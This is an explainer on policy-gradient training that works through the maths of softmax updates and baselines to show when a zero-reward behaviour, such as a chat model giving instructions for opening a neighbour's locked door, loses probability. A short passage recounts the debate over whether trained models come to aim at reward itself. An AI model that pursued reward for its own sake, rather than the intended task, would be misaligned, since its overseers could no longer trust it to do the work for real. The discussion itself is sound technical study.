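# Why Zero Reward Under Policy-Gradient Training Does Not Actively Unlearn a Behaviour

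## The update rule and three meanings of zero

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a judge or a program gives that output a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high scores become more common. Policy-gradient methods are the branch of reinforcement learning that adjusts the probabilities of the outputs directly. Developers use them to train language models to solve mathematics problems, write code and handle dangerous requests safely.

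Suppose a user asks a chat model how to open a neighbour's locked front door. The model refuses and suggests a locksmith 50% of the time, replies with generalities about locks 30% of the time, and gives working instructions 20% of the time. The trainers want the instructions to stop, so they set the reward for that answer to zero. Whether this makes the answer less likely depends on the rewards for the other answers and on the number the algorithm subtracts from the reward before updating the model.

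Some developers do more than withhold reward from unsafe outputs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's account of a safety training method for GPT-5, describes a reward that penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and credits helpful ones. A penalty is a reward lower than the alternatives to a behaviour receive, and is usually negative. A reward of zero is therefore a penalty if refusing earns 1, but not if refusing also earns 0.

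### Policy, logits and samples

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. In the Stanford lecture notes *Policy Gradient Methods*, Van Roy (2025) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the network's weights and biases as the adjustable parameters. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in a given state. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole response, so the policy is also a distribution over complete responses to a prompt. The effect of a reward is easier to follow in terms of complete responses.

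The probabilities come from raw scores, the logits. A function called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since adding the same number to every logit cancels out in the fraction. The probabilities sum to one, so one response's probability can rise only if the total for the others falls by the same amount.

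In policy-gradient training, the model learns from responses it generates itself, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it imitates answers that people supply. The algorithm samples a response from the current policy, obtains its reward, updates the parameters, and then samples again from the changed policy. A response that is never sampled never receives a score, so neither a zero nor a large negative score can affect it directly.

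### The REINFORCE update

The basic rule dates from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each trial, every weight w in the network changes by

Δw = α × (r − b) × ∂ ln p / ∂w

where α is the step size, r the reward and p the probability that the network gave to the output it has just produced. The last factor, which Williams named the characteristic eligibility, is the direction in which w has to move to make that same output more probable. The number b is the baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. It may depend on the prompt and on past rewards but not on the response under judgement. The difference r − b is the advantage. Williams named the rule REINFORCE, a rather strained acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility".

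For a softmax policy the eligibility has a simple form. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, works out the change in each logit after one sample with advantage A and step size η:

Δzᵢ = η × A × (1 − pᵢ) for the sampled response

Δzᵢ = −η × A × pᵢ for every other response

These logit changes sum to zero. A positive advantage raises the sampled response's logit and lowers every other response's logit in proportion to that response's probability, and a negative advantage does the reverse. The factor 1 − p makes the update larger when the sampled response was less likely. At a probability of 10%, the sampled logit moves by 0.9 times the product of the step size and the advantage, compared with 0.1 times that product at 90%.

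The update rule is still used. *RLAX* (2025) describes a large distributed system for training language models and includes a version of REINFORCE whose baseline is the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. The popular algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) also uses this baseline.

Applied to the locked door, with a step size of 1 (far larger than any real one, so that the changes are visible), the formula gives these results after a single sample:

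| Sampled response | Reward | Baseline | Refusal | Generalities | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Instructions | 0 | 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Instructions | 0 | 0.5 | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 68% | 18% | 14% |

The same answer with zero reward stays at 20% under one baseline and drops to 12% under another. In the last row, the instructions lose almost as much probability without being sampled, because softmax lowers every other response's probability when the refusal's rises. The table simplifies by giving each response its own logit. In a neural network, responses share weights, so a change meant for one carries over to others.

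### Zero reward, zero advantage and dropped samples

People who speak of giving a behaviour "zero" may have any of three situations in mind.

A reward of zero stops the update only if the baseline is also zero. Williams pointed out that for a unit with two possible outputs, rewards of 0 or 1 and no baseline, his rule is the same as "linear reward-inaction", an older scheme for learning automata. After a success, the unit shifts towards the output it chose, and after a failure it doesn't change. He compared this with the "reward-penalty" rule of Andrew Barto and colleagues, which has an additional term for failures. When the reward is zero, that term shifts the unit towards the output it did not choose. The designer sets the strength of the term, and setting it to zero turns the rule back into reward-inaction. Researchers in this field had therefore explicitly distinguished withholding a reward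 from acting against a failure long before anyone trained a chat model.

Zero advantage means that the reward equals the baseline. A perfect answer with a reward of 1 has zero advantage if the baseline is 1, as does an answer with zero reward if the baseline is 0. *Zero Collapse* (2026), which studies tasks where the reward drops off abruptly, explains that samples with zero reward carry a negative weight in the update when the baseline is positive, but contribute nothing under raw rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the same condition in its summary of REINFORCE, which says that low-reward outputs lose probability when their weight is negative "after baseline", so a low reward alone is not enough.

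A negative reward can also make a response more likely. *RLP* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning during pretraining, gives a worked example with four candidate pieces of reasoning, each with a probability of 25%, whose rewards are −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. The mean reward is −0.55, so the least bad candidate has an advantage of about +0.33, and one update raises its probability to 29.3%.

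In a tie, every response under comparison earns the same reward. If the baseline is the mean of those rewards, all the advantages are zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Ties happen often enough in practice that *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a guide organised around failed training runs, has a chapter on them under the name "advantage collapse". It lists the spread of scores within the group as the first thing to check when the reward stays at zero.

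In the remaining case, trainers may flag a response and leave it out of the update, which is called screening here. The response then contributes no gradient, whatever its reward would have been. Without a baseline, screening a response has the same effect as giving it zero reward. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, shows this in an appendix for rewards of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With these rewards, the REINFORCE update points in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers after discarding the wrong ones.

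With a baseline, giving a sample zero reward is no longer equivalent to dropping it, and the effect of dropping it depends on whether the trainers do so before or after computing the mean. Suppose four samples for the locked-door prompt include three refusals with reward 1 and one set of instructions with reward 0, so the mean is 0.75. If the trainers keep all four, each refusal has an advantage of 0.25 and the instructions have −0.75. If they drop the instructions after computing the mean, the refusals keep their advantage of 0.25, and the instructions still lose probability as the refusals gain it. If they drop the instructions before computing the mean, the baseline rises to 1, each refusal has an advantage of 0, and the probability of the instructions doesn't change.

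On a single prompt, and ignoring any other terms in the training objective, a behaviour's probability stays the same when every response in the update has zero advantage. Giving one response zero reward without a baseline, or dropping it from the update, removes only that response's own contribution. The update can still make the behaviour less likely by raising the probability of other responses.

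### Lower probability and lost ability

The update rule can unlearn a behaviour only in the sense of making it less likely on the prompts where it used to appear, which is weaker than erasing the ability. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero while the logits are finite, so if training lowers the probability of the instructions to 0.1%, about one request in a thousand still gets them. What the network has learned about locks may also remain in its weights and appear in responses to differently worded requests. Some researchers reserve "unlearning" for removing that underlying knowledge, which is harder and requires other methods.

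The probability of a harmful answer can fall in two ways. The algorithm may sample the answer and lower its probability because its advantage is negative, which is the most natural reading of "actively unlearning". Or it may raise the probability of other answers, leaving the harmful one with a smaller share, as in the last row of the table.

Many readers in AI alignment first met this mechanical view of reward in Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. Turner argued that reward in policy-gradient training strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained model need not come to value reward for its own sake. Ringer's *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022) restated part of the argument more simply, explaining that the reward never reaches the model and that training only uses it afterwards to select new parameters. Critics replied that a policy that aims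 at reward would score well, so gradient descent may well find one, and some thought the point was already familiar from earlier work.

The update rule is the same on either side of that dispute, but it shows a weakness in Ringer's main analogy. Ringer compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding those that do and killing those that don't. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the dogs that stay standing survive. They become a smaller share of the population because the others multiply, and if no dog sits, the population does not change.

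### The claim and its difficulty

A reward of zero does not by itself remove a behaviour. The behaviour becomes less likely if its alternatives earn more on average, stays equally likely if they earn the same, and can become more likely if they earn less.

A reward of zero is not special in itself. Adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as subtracting that constant from the baseline, and Williams proved that the average update is the same for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output. Scores of 0 and 1 therefore train a model in the same average direction as scores of −1 and 0, or of 5 and 6.

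The same difficulty applies to the distinction between pushing an answer down and crowding it out. Suppose that only the refusal earns 1 and the other two answers earn 0. With a baseline of 0, the instructions become less likely only because the refusal is sometimes sampled and becomes more likely. With a baseline of 0.5, part of the fall comes from samples of the instructions themselves. The average change in the instructions' logit is −0.1 times the step size in both cases, so an observer who saw only the average could not tell which had happened.

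The claim holds only as a statement about differences in reward. Training changes how often the instructions appear according to the reward gap, which is the average reward of the alternatives minus the reward of the behaviour itself. Giving the behaviour zero sets only one of those two values. If the refusal earns 1, the zero works as a penalty. But if a faulty scoring rule gives the refusal 0 as well, the instructions can keep appearing in one reply out of five for as long as training lasts.

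## Theory of the average update: an unrewarded behaviour falls only if something else earns more

A single update depends on the baseline and on which response the model samples. Averaging over all possible responses removes both dependencies and gives a formula that contains only probabilities and rewards. Real training runs vary around this average because they use a limited number of samples. The formula also leaves out entropy bonuses and KL penalties, which can change probabilities without any reward. It assumes each response has its own logit, although most real behaviours consist of many responses.

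Suppose an early version of the chat model answers the locked-door question with working instructions 60% of the time, refuses and suggests a locksmith 30% of the time, and talks about locks in general 10% of the time. We call these the harmful, good and other responses.

### The exact gradient

The policy's average reward is R = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. The policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to its effect on R. Differentiating the softmax function shows how one logit affects the probabilities:

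∂pᵢ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

∂pⱼ/∂zᵢ = −pᵢpⱼ for every other response j

Multiplying each of these by the reward of the response concerned and adding them up gives

∂R/∂zᵢ = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ = pᵢ(rᵢ − R)

Each response's logit therefore moves by the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) build their proofs on this formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Averaging Li's single-sample changes gives the same result. The model samples response i with probability pᵢ, so those samples contribute pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(rᵢ − b) to the average change in i's logit, and each other response j contributes −pᵢpⱼ(rⱼ − b). The baseline b cancels when these contributions are added.

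If the good response earns 1 and the others earn 0, R is 0.3. Per unit of step size, the harmful logit changes by 0.6 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.18, the good logit by 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.21, and the other logit by 0.1 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.03. The harmful and other responses earn the same reward, but the harmful logit falls six times as fast because the harmful response is six times as common.

The logit change can also be written using the reward gap G, which is the average reward of the alternatives minus the behaviour's own reward. R is a weighted average of these two rewards, so rᵢ − R equals −(1 − pᵢ)G, and the logit changes by −pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)G. In the example, the good response makes up three quarters of the alternatives to the harmful one, so G is 0.75 and the harmful response's logit again falls by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.18.

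### Why a constant added to every reward cancels

If every reward rises by a constant c, the average reward also rises by c:

(rᵢ + c) − (R + c) = rᵢ − R

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. Suppose a model gives a harmful response with probability 0.6 and a good one with probability 0.4. If the harmful response earns 0 and the good one earns 1, the average reward is 0.4, and the average gradient for the harmful logit is 0.6 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.24. If they earn −1 and 0 instead, the average reward is −0.6, and the gradient is 0.6 × (−1 + 0.6), which is also −0.24.

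The result also holds for a neural network whose responses share weights. Adding c to every reward raises the average reward of every possible policy by c, so the direction of steepest improvement does not change. The constant can differ between prompts, as long as it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

In the three-response example, rewards of (0, 1, 0) for harmful, good and other responses produce the same average update as (−1, 0, −1), even though the first scheme appears to reward good behaviour and the second to punish everything else. Doubling all the rewards, however, doubles the size of the update because it doubles every gap between them.

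### From logits to probabilities

A falling logit does not guarantee a falling probability, because softmax depends on how the logits compare with one another. Writing gᵢ for pᵢ(rᵢ − R), the probabilities change at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(gᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ)

where t is the number of updates times the step size, and the steps are small. A response gains probability if its logit changes by more than the average logit change, weighted by probability. With rewards (0, 1, 0), this average is −0.048, so the three rates are:

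- harmful: 0.6 × (−0.18 + 0.048) = −0.079
- good: 0.3 × (0.21 + 0.048) = +0.077
- other: 0.1 × (−0.03 + 0.048) = +0.002

The other response becomes more likely even though it earned nothing and the policy's average reward was above zero. Its logit falls, but the logit of the much more common harmful response falls faster, and some of the probability that the harmful response loses goes to the other response. The increase is tiny in this case. Under the equation, the other response peaks at about 10.04% and then declines.

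The increase can be much larger when the harmful response is the rare one. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 1% harmful, 5% good and 94% other, with the same rewards of (0, 1, 0). The harmful response more than doubles, to about 2.1%, by the time the good response reaches 46%, and falls back below 1% only after the good response passes 91%. A developer who stopped training halfway would have a model that gives the harmful response more often than it did before training.

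*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) reports the same effect in a guessing game called matching pennies. A learner tries to match an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner can also forfeit, which always gives a reward of −1. When the opponent switches to tails, the learner is still playing heads almost every time, so the logit for heads falls only slowly at first. The logit for forfeiting falls even more slowly because the learner so rarely forfeits. The gap between the two logits therefore shrinks, and forfeiting becomes more likely for a time, although it is never better than playing heads or tails.

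A behaviour that is at least as common as any other response, and earns no more than any of them, always loses probability unless all the rewards are equal, because no other logit falls further. The harmful response at 60% meets this condition, so a reward of zero reduces its probability as long as the good response earns 1.

With three or more responses, a behaviour can also lose probability for a while when nothing else earns more. Mei and colleagues simulated rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 for responses with starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Subtracting 1 turns these rewards into 0, −0.1 and −0.9, so the rarest response has a reward of zero and is also the best. The policy first moved towards the second-best response, and the best one lost probability. The policy took more than 7,000 updates to leave this region. When Mei and colleagues swapped the starting probabilities of the two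 better responses, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 updates.

These reversals are temporary if the rewards stay fixed. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equation to a language model treated as a mixture of fixed policies. It proves that, under exact gradient ascent, the share of every policy with less than the highest reward tends to zero. So a behaviour with zero reward eventually falls towards zero if anything else earns more, though not always steadily.

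They also tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They first fine-tuned it to respond to multiple-choice questions as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning on the A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not refusals. Bob's share fell from about one half to zero. Training on the B questions instead removed Alice. The refusals disappeared without a penalty because the model was already producing answers that earned more. Because of the names, the model chooses between the two policies once, at the start of the response, so the simple equation fits this case better than it would fit most behaviours.

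### What a penalty adds

The table compares five reward schemes for the original example, with 60% harmful, 30% good and 10% other. Some rows do not add up exactly to zero because of rounding.

| Rewards (harmful, good, other) | Average reward | Harmful | Good | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | −0.079 | +0.077 | +0.002 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | −0.3 | −0.173 | +0.157 | +0.016 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | −0.6 | −0.094 | +0.079 | +0.014 |
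| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1, −1) | −0.4 | +0.094 | −0.079 | −0.014 |

At a given policy, the rates are linear in the rewards, so the row for (−1, 1, 0) is the sum of the rows for (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). A penalty of 1 on the harmful response lowers its rate of change by 0.094 whether or not the good response is rewarded.

When the good response already earns 1, the penalty widens the existing reward gap and makes the harmful response fall about twice as fast. Developers could get much of this effect without a penalty by raising the reward for the good response from 1 to 2. The harmful response then changes at a rate of −0.158, compared with −0.173 under the penalty.

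When all three responses earn 0, the update is zero, and a larger step size or multiplied rewards would leave it at zero. A penalty of −1 for the harmful response changes the update by creating a difference between their rewards. This situation arises if the scoring program can recognise a harmful answer but not a good one. Rewarding every harmless response with 1 would have the same average effect as the penalty, since (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 0) differ only by a constant.

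In the last row, the harmful response still has a reward of zero but becomes more likely, because the trainers have penalised everything else and zero is now the best score. A scoring program that penalised refusals as unhelpful but did not detect harmful instructions would produce this result.

When the harmful response is penalised, whichever of the other two responses is more common at the start gains more probability. With rewards of (−1, 0, 0), the refusal starts three times as common as general talk about locks and gains probability 5.5 times as fast. By the time the harmful response has dropped to 1%, the refusal has about 95% and the general talk about 4%. If the general talk had started as the more common of the two, it would have gained the advantage instead.

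Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, among responses tied for the highest reward, the ratio of an initially more common response to a less common one keeps growing. One of their experiments is consistent with this. They trained a model on examples from three policies, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions then rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally and gave the 2024 policy nothing. The 2025 policy's share rose to 81%. If the two rewarded policies had kept their initial 3:1 ratio, that share could not have exceeded 75%, but the difference is small enough that other features of the training could explain it. A further round on 2026 questions, where only the 2026 policy earned reward, raised that policy's share to 96%.

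### The natural gradient and the replicator equation

Some of the behaviour described so far arises because the ordinary gradient measures the size of an update by how far the logits move. Equal changes in a logit can have very different effects on a response's probability. With two responses, adding 1 to the logit of one raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 99.9% to 99.96%.

The natural policy gradient instead measures how far the probability distribution moves, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter. For softmax, the method uses a pseudoinverse, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and so the matrix has no ordinary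 inverse. When each response has its own logit, the Fisher matrix is also the matrix that converts rewards into the ordinary gradient. The pseudoinverse cancels that conversion, so each logit changes by its response's advantage, without the extra factor pᵢ.

In terms of probabilities, one step of size η gives

new pᵢ ∝ pᵢ × exp(η(rᵢ − R))

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies this as the classical multiplicative weights algorithm from online learning, with the advantages as its inputs. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) describes the same step as choosing the policy that best balances higher reward against KL divergence from the current one. The result also covers decisions that unfold over several states, where the value of an action includes later rewards. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms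 Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the update in such a setting.

For small steps, it becomes the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − R)

In that field, pᵢ is the share of a population that follows strategy i, and a strategy spreads when its payoff is above average. Ringer's comparison of training with breeding dogs fits this equation better than it fits the ordinary gradient. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) derives the same selection effect for natural policy gradients, with additional terms for noise.

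Under the replicator equation, rewards of (0, 1, 0) change the probability of the harmful response at a rate of −0.18, the good one at +0.21 and the other one at −0.03. These rates equal the logit changes under the ordinary gradient, but because they apply directly to probabilities, every response with a below-average reward becomes less likely from the start. The ratio between the probabilities of two responses with equal rewards stays fixed. In the example where the harmful response starts at 1%, it would be at about 0.57% when the good response reached 46%, rather than 2.1% as under the ordinary gradient.

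Under the replicator equation, the sign of the reward gap determines at every moment whether a behaviour's probability rises or falls. When all behaviours earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so a zero reward does not lower a behaviour's probability under the natural gradient either.

REINFORCE follows the ordinary gradient on average. Hennes and colleagues propose a one-line change to policy-gradient algorithms that skips the derivative of the softmax, so the logits move in proportion to the advantages alone. For a single decision with separate logits, this gives the replicator equation in discrete steps. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the change makes updates noisier when training relies on sampled responses.

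### Slow unlearning near certainty

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the ordinary gradient becomes very small when a behaviour is almost certain. When the harmful response has a probability of 99.9%, it determines nearly all of the average reward, so its advantage is close to zero. The good response has a large advantage, but it accounts for only 0.1% of responses.

The delay can be worked out exactly for two responses. Let L = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of the harmful response, which equals the difference between the two logits. The harmful logit falls at a rate of p(1 − p)G and the good logit rises at the same rate, so

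dL/dt = −2p(1 − p)G = −G/(1 + cosh L)

where cosh L = (eᴸ + e⁻ᴸ)/2. Integrating from the starting log-odds D down to zero, the point at which both responses have a probability of one half, gives

number of updates ≈ (D + sinh D)/(ηG)

where sinh D = (eᴰ − e⁻ᴰ)/2 and η is the step size. The natural gradient changes the log-odds at a constant rate of −G, so it needs about D/(ηG) updates. The table shows the number of updates multiplied by the step size.

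| Starting probability | Ordinary gradient, gap 1 | Ordinary gradient, gap 2 | Natural gradient, gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 54 | 27 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 506 | 253 | 6.9 |

A unit of step size means something different for each method, so the columns are best compared by how quickly they grow. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the time by more than nine under the ordinary gradient but increases it by only half under the natural gradient.

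If the good response earns +1, scoring the bad one −1 instead of 0 doubles the gap between their rewards and halves the time needed to unlearn the bad one. A model that gives the bad response 99.9% of the time still needs 253 units of time, nearly five times as long as a 99% habit takes without a penalty. Unlearning the 99.9% habit as quickly as that would require a gap of more than 9. How often the model already behaves badly can therefore matter more than whether trainers score bad behaviour as 0 or −1.

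The last traces of a behaviour are just as slow to remove. The formula is symmetric around one half, so reducing the harmful response from 50% to 1% takes another 54 units at gap 1, and reducing it from 50% to 0.1% takes 506. Mei and colleagues prove more generally that, with fixed rewards and a step size of at most 1, the shortfall from the best possible average reward eventually shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

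Hennes and colleagues compared the ordinary gradient with their replicator-style update in two simplified forms of poker and the bidding game Goofspiel. The policies were small neural networks, and they reversed the sign of all rewards at fixed intervals without resetting the networks. Across 40 random starting points per game, the replicator-style update adapted faster in all three.

### Why undoing n updates takes at least n more

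Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, study how many updates it takes to unlearn a behaviour that training itself has reinforced. They start with two equally likely actions, apply n updates with a value of 1 for one action and 0 for the other, and then swap the values. In their terms, the policy has unlearned the earlier updates when it returns to the starting probabilities. They prove that softmax policy gradient needs at least n updates after the swap to do this.

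This happens because swapping the two values reverses the direction of the update at any given policy but leaves its size the same. The policy therefore has to go back the way it came, through the region near certainty where updates are small. The return can take slightly longer because its first step starts from the most extreme policy reached, where the gradient is smaller than at the last forward step.

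If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, the return takes at least 3n − 4√n + 1 updates, or about 3n when n is large. The total distance covered by such steps grows roughly as 2√t. Covering the distance of the first n updates again requires doubling √t, which means continuing until update 4n.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes propose an alternative called the cross-entropy update. It treats the action with the highest estimated value as the correct answer and applies the gradient used in ordinary classification training. That action's logit rises by η(1 − p), where p is its probability, and every other logit falls by η times its own probability. If the harmful response has a probability of 99% and the good response now has the higher estimated value, the good response's logit rises by 0.99η, compared with 0.0099η under policy gradient with a value gap of 1.

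The update is large when the best action is rare and small when it is common, so the policy returns much faster than it moved away. After n updates in one direction with step size η, returning takes at most 2 + (1/η) ln(1 + 2ηn) updates. For n = 1,000 and η = 1, that is fewer than ten, compared with at least 1,000 for policy gradient.

The faster update requires an estimate of which action is best and doesn't account for how much better that action is, so noisy estimates can make it favour the wrong action. It can also lower the average reward. Laroche and Tachet des Combes give an example with values of 0.99, 1 and 0 in which one update reduces the average from 0.98996 to 0.98988. They also introduce a modified version that avoids this by lowering all the inferior actions' logits by the same amount.

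Learning slows further when decisions depend on one another, because an early decision may look wrong until the policy has corrected all the later ones. In a "domino" problem built to show this, the number of policy-gradient updates needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Laroche and Tachet des Combes describe the problem as a thought experiment that exaggerates the slowdown seen in practice.

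Their experiments show a milder effect. In one task, an agent can leave a chain of states early for a moderate reward or walk to the end for a larger one. Policy gradient first learns to leave early and then has to reverse this, starting from the far end of the chain. The cross-entropy updates reached the halfway mark between the two strategies soonest, and their lead over policy gradient grew with the length of the chain. Policy gradient was also very slow in a version with a third action that ended the episode without reward.

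The result was different in randomly generated tasks with 100 states that required little long-range planning. The cross-entropy updates performed worst there because the value estimates were unstable, unless half of the updates used data from a separate exploring agent. Their advantage thus appeared mainly where the policy had to reverse an established habit. All of these tasks were small enough for every action in every state to have its own parameter, and Laroche and Tachet des Combes left testing with neural networks to future work.

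## Theory of single samples and the baseline: when a zero pushes down, does nothing or pushes up

Training estimates the average update from a limited number of sampled responses. The baseline cancels out of the average, but it determines whether the update from a single harmful answer with zero reward lowers, leaves unchanged or raises that answer's probability.

### One harmful answer under three baselines

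The chat model from the previous section gives working instructions 60% of the time, refuses 30% of the time and talks about locks in general 10% of the time. Suppose it produces the instructions once and receives a reward of 0. The advantage is then 0 − b. The logit of the instructions changes by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 times the advantage, and the other two logits change by −0.3 and −0.1 times the advantage. With a step size of 1, the results are:

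| Baseline | Advantage | Logit changes (harmful, good, other) | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.12, +0.09, +0.03 | 55%, 34%, 11% |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.12, −0.09, −0.03 | 65%, 26%, 9% |

The baseline of 0.3 is the policy's average reward when the refusal gets a reward of 1 and the other responses get 0. With a baseline of −0.3, the update reinforces the harmful answer even though its reward is 0.

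### How a baseline becomes negative

A baseline that tracks the average reward turns negative when the scoring program penalises other mistakes but misses the harmful one. If refusals receive −1 for being unhelpful and the other two responses receive 0, the average reward is −0.3. The harmful answer then gains on the average update as well.

A baseline can also be negative because it is out of date. Suppose the trainers correct the scoring program so that refusals earn 1, but the baseline is still −0.3 from earlier training. Each sample of the harmful answer still raises that answer's logit, but the average update now lowers it, because the refusal samples, with an advantage of 1.3, push it down by more than the harmful samples push it up.

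In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed the first kind of negative baseline while training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct. Correct judgements earned 0.5 or 1, wrong ones earned −1 or −2, and the baseline was GRPO's group average. One wrong judgement received −1 when the group average was −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of the responses were failures with a positive advantage.

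They fix this by stopping the baseline from falling below a threshold for correct answers, here 0. The wrong judgement in the example then has an advantage of −1. After training on coding problems, the modified algorithm did slightly better than the original on mathematics, solving 90.1% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts compared with 88.8%. It did slightly worse on coding, at 87.2% compared with 87.8%.

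This remedy would not remove the harmful answer in the locked-door example. With a baseline of 0, a sample of the instructions has an advantage of 0, but a penalised refusal has an advantage of −1 and raises the harmful logit by 0.6. Refusals make up 30% of samples, so the harmful logit rises by 0.18 on average, the same as before the change. Moving the baseline does not change the reward gap, so the trainers have to correct the rewards.

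### Which samples carry the update

With rewards of 0 for the harmful response, 1 for the good one and 0 for the other, the harmful logit falls by 0.18 on average per unit of step size. The next table splits that change by which response the model sampled, with each response's contribution weighted by its probability.

| Baseline | From harmful samples | From good samples | From other samples | Total |
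|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +0.072 | −0.234 | −0.018 | −0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 0.3 | −0.072 | −0.126 | +0.018 | −0.18 |
| 1 | −0.24 | 0 | +0.06 | −0.18 |

With a baseline of 0, the harmful answer loses probability only when the model refuses. With a baseline of 1, a refusal earns a reward equal to the baseline, so the harmful answer loses probability only when the model samples it. The positive numbers in the fourth column appear because a below-baseline score for general talk about locks raises every other logit, including the harmful answer's.

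Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on science questions with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. They replaced GRPO's usual baseline with a constant 0, so that only correct answers produced updates, or a constant 1, so that only wrong answers did. Both versions reached about the same first-attempt accuracy as standard GRPO, whether they trained on 8 examples or 1,024. This is the expected result when the average update is unchanged and the batches are large enough for sampling noise to matter little.

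Sampling noise matters much more when the model almost always produces the same behaviour. Suppose the harmful response has a probability of 99.9% and earns 0, while a refusal earns 1. Without a baseline, the harmful response becomes less likely only when the model samples a refusal, which happens about once in 1,000 samples. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples contain no refusal, in which case the policy does not change.

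Using the average reward of 0.001 as the baseline barely helps. All the harmful samples together then supply about 0.1% of the average update, and the rare refusals still supply nearly all the rest. With a fixed baseline of 1, the update would come from the harmful samples instead. Each would lower the harmful logit by 0.001 times the step size, whereas without a baseline a single refusal lowers it by 0.999 times the step size. The average update would be the same, but it would no longer depend on sampling a rare refusal.

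A baseline of −1 has the opposite effect. Every harmful sample now raises the harmful logit by 0.001, and a refusal lowers it by about 2. The baseline again leaves the average update unchanged, but until a refusal is sampled, each update makes refusals less likely.

### Committal and non-committal baselines

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this self-reinforcing pattern committal behaviour. A low baseline gives most samples a positive advantage, so the policy commits to the actions it happened to sample first. They call the opposite pattern non-committal behaviour. It occurs with a high baseline, which gives most samples a negative advantage, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat its recent actions and keeps trying others.

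They demonstrated the danger in a two-armed bandit, where the policy repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. They used the natural policy gradient with a baseline of −1 and did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the zero-reward arm in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

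The update rule explains how this happens. Let p be the probability of the better arm and L its log-odds. One draw changes L by

η(1 − b)/p after the better arm

ηb/(1 − p) after the zero-reward arm

where η is the step size and b the baseline. Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives an average change of η for every baseline, so on average the policy always improves. But when b is −1, each draw of the zero-reward arm lowers L by at least η. With a step size of 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, successive draws of that arm raise its probability from 50% to 73%, 84%, 91% and 94%. The chance that the policy draws it every time, forever, works out at about 24%.

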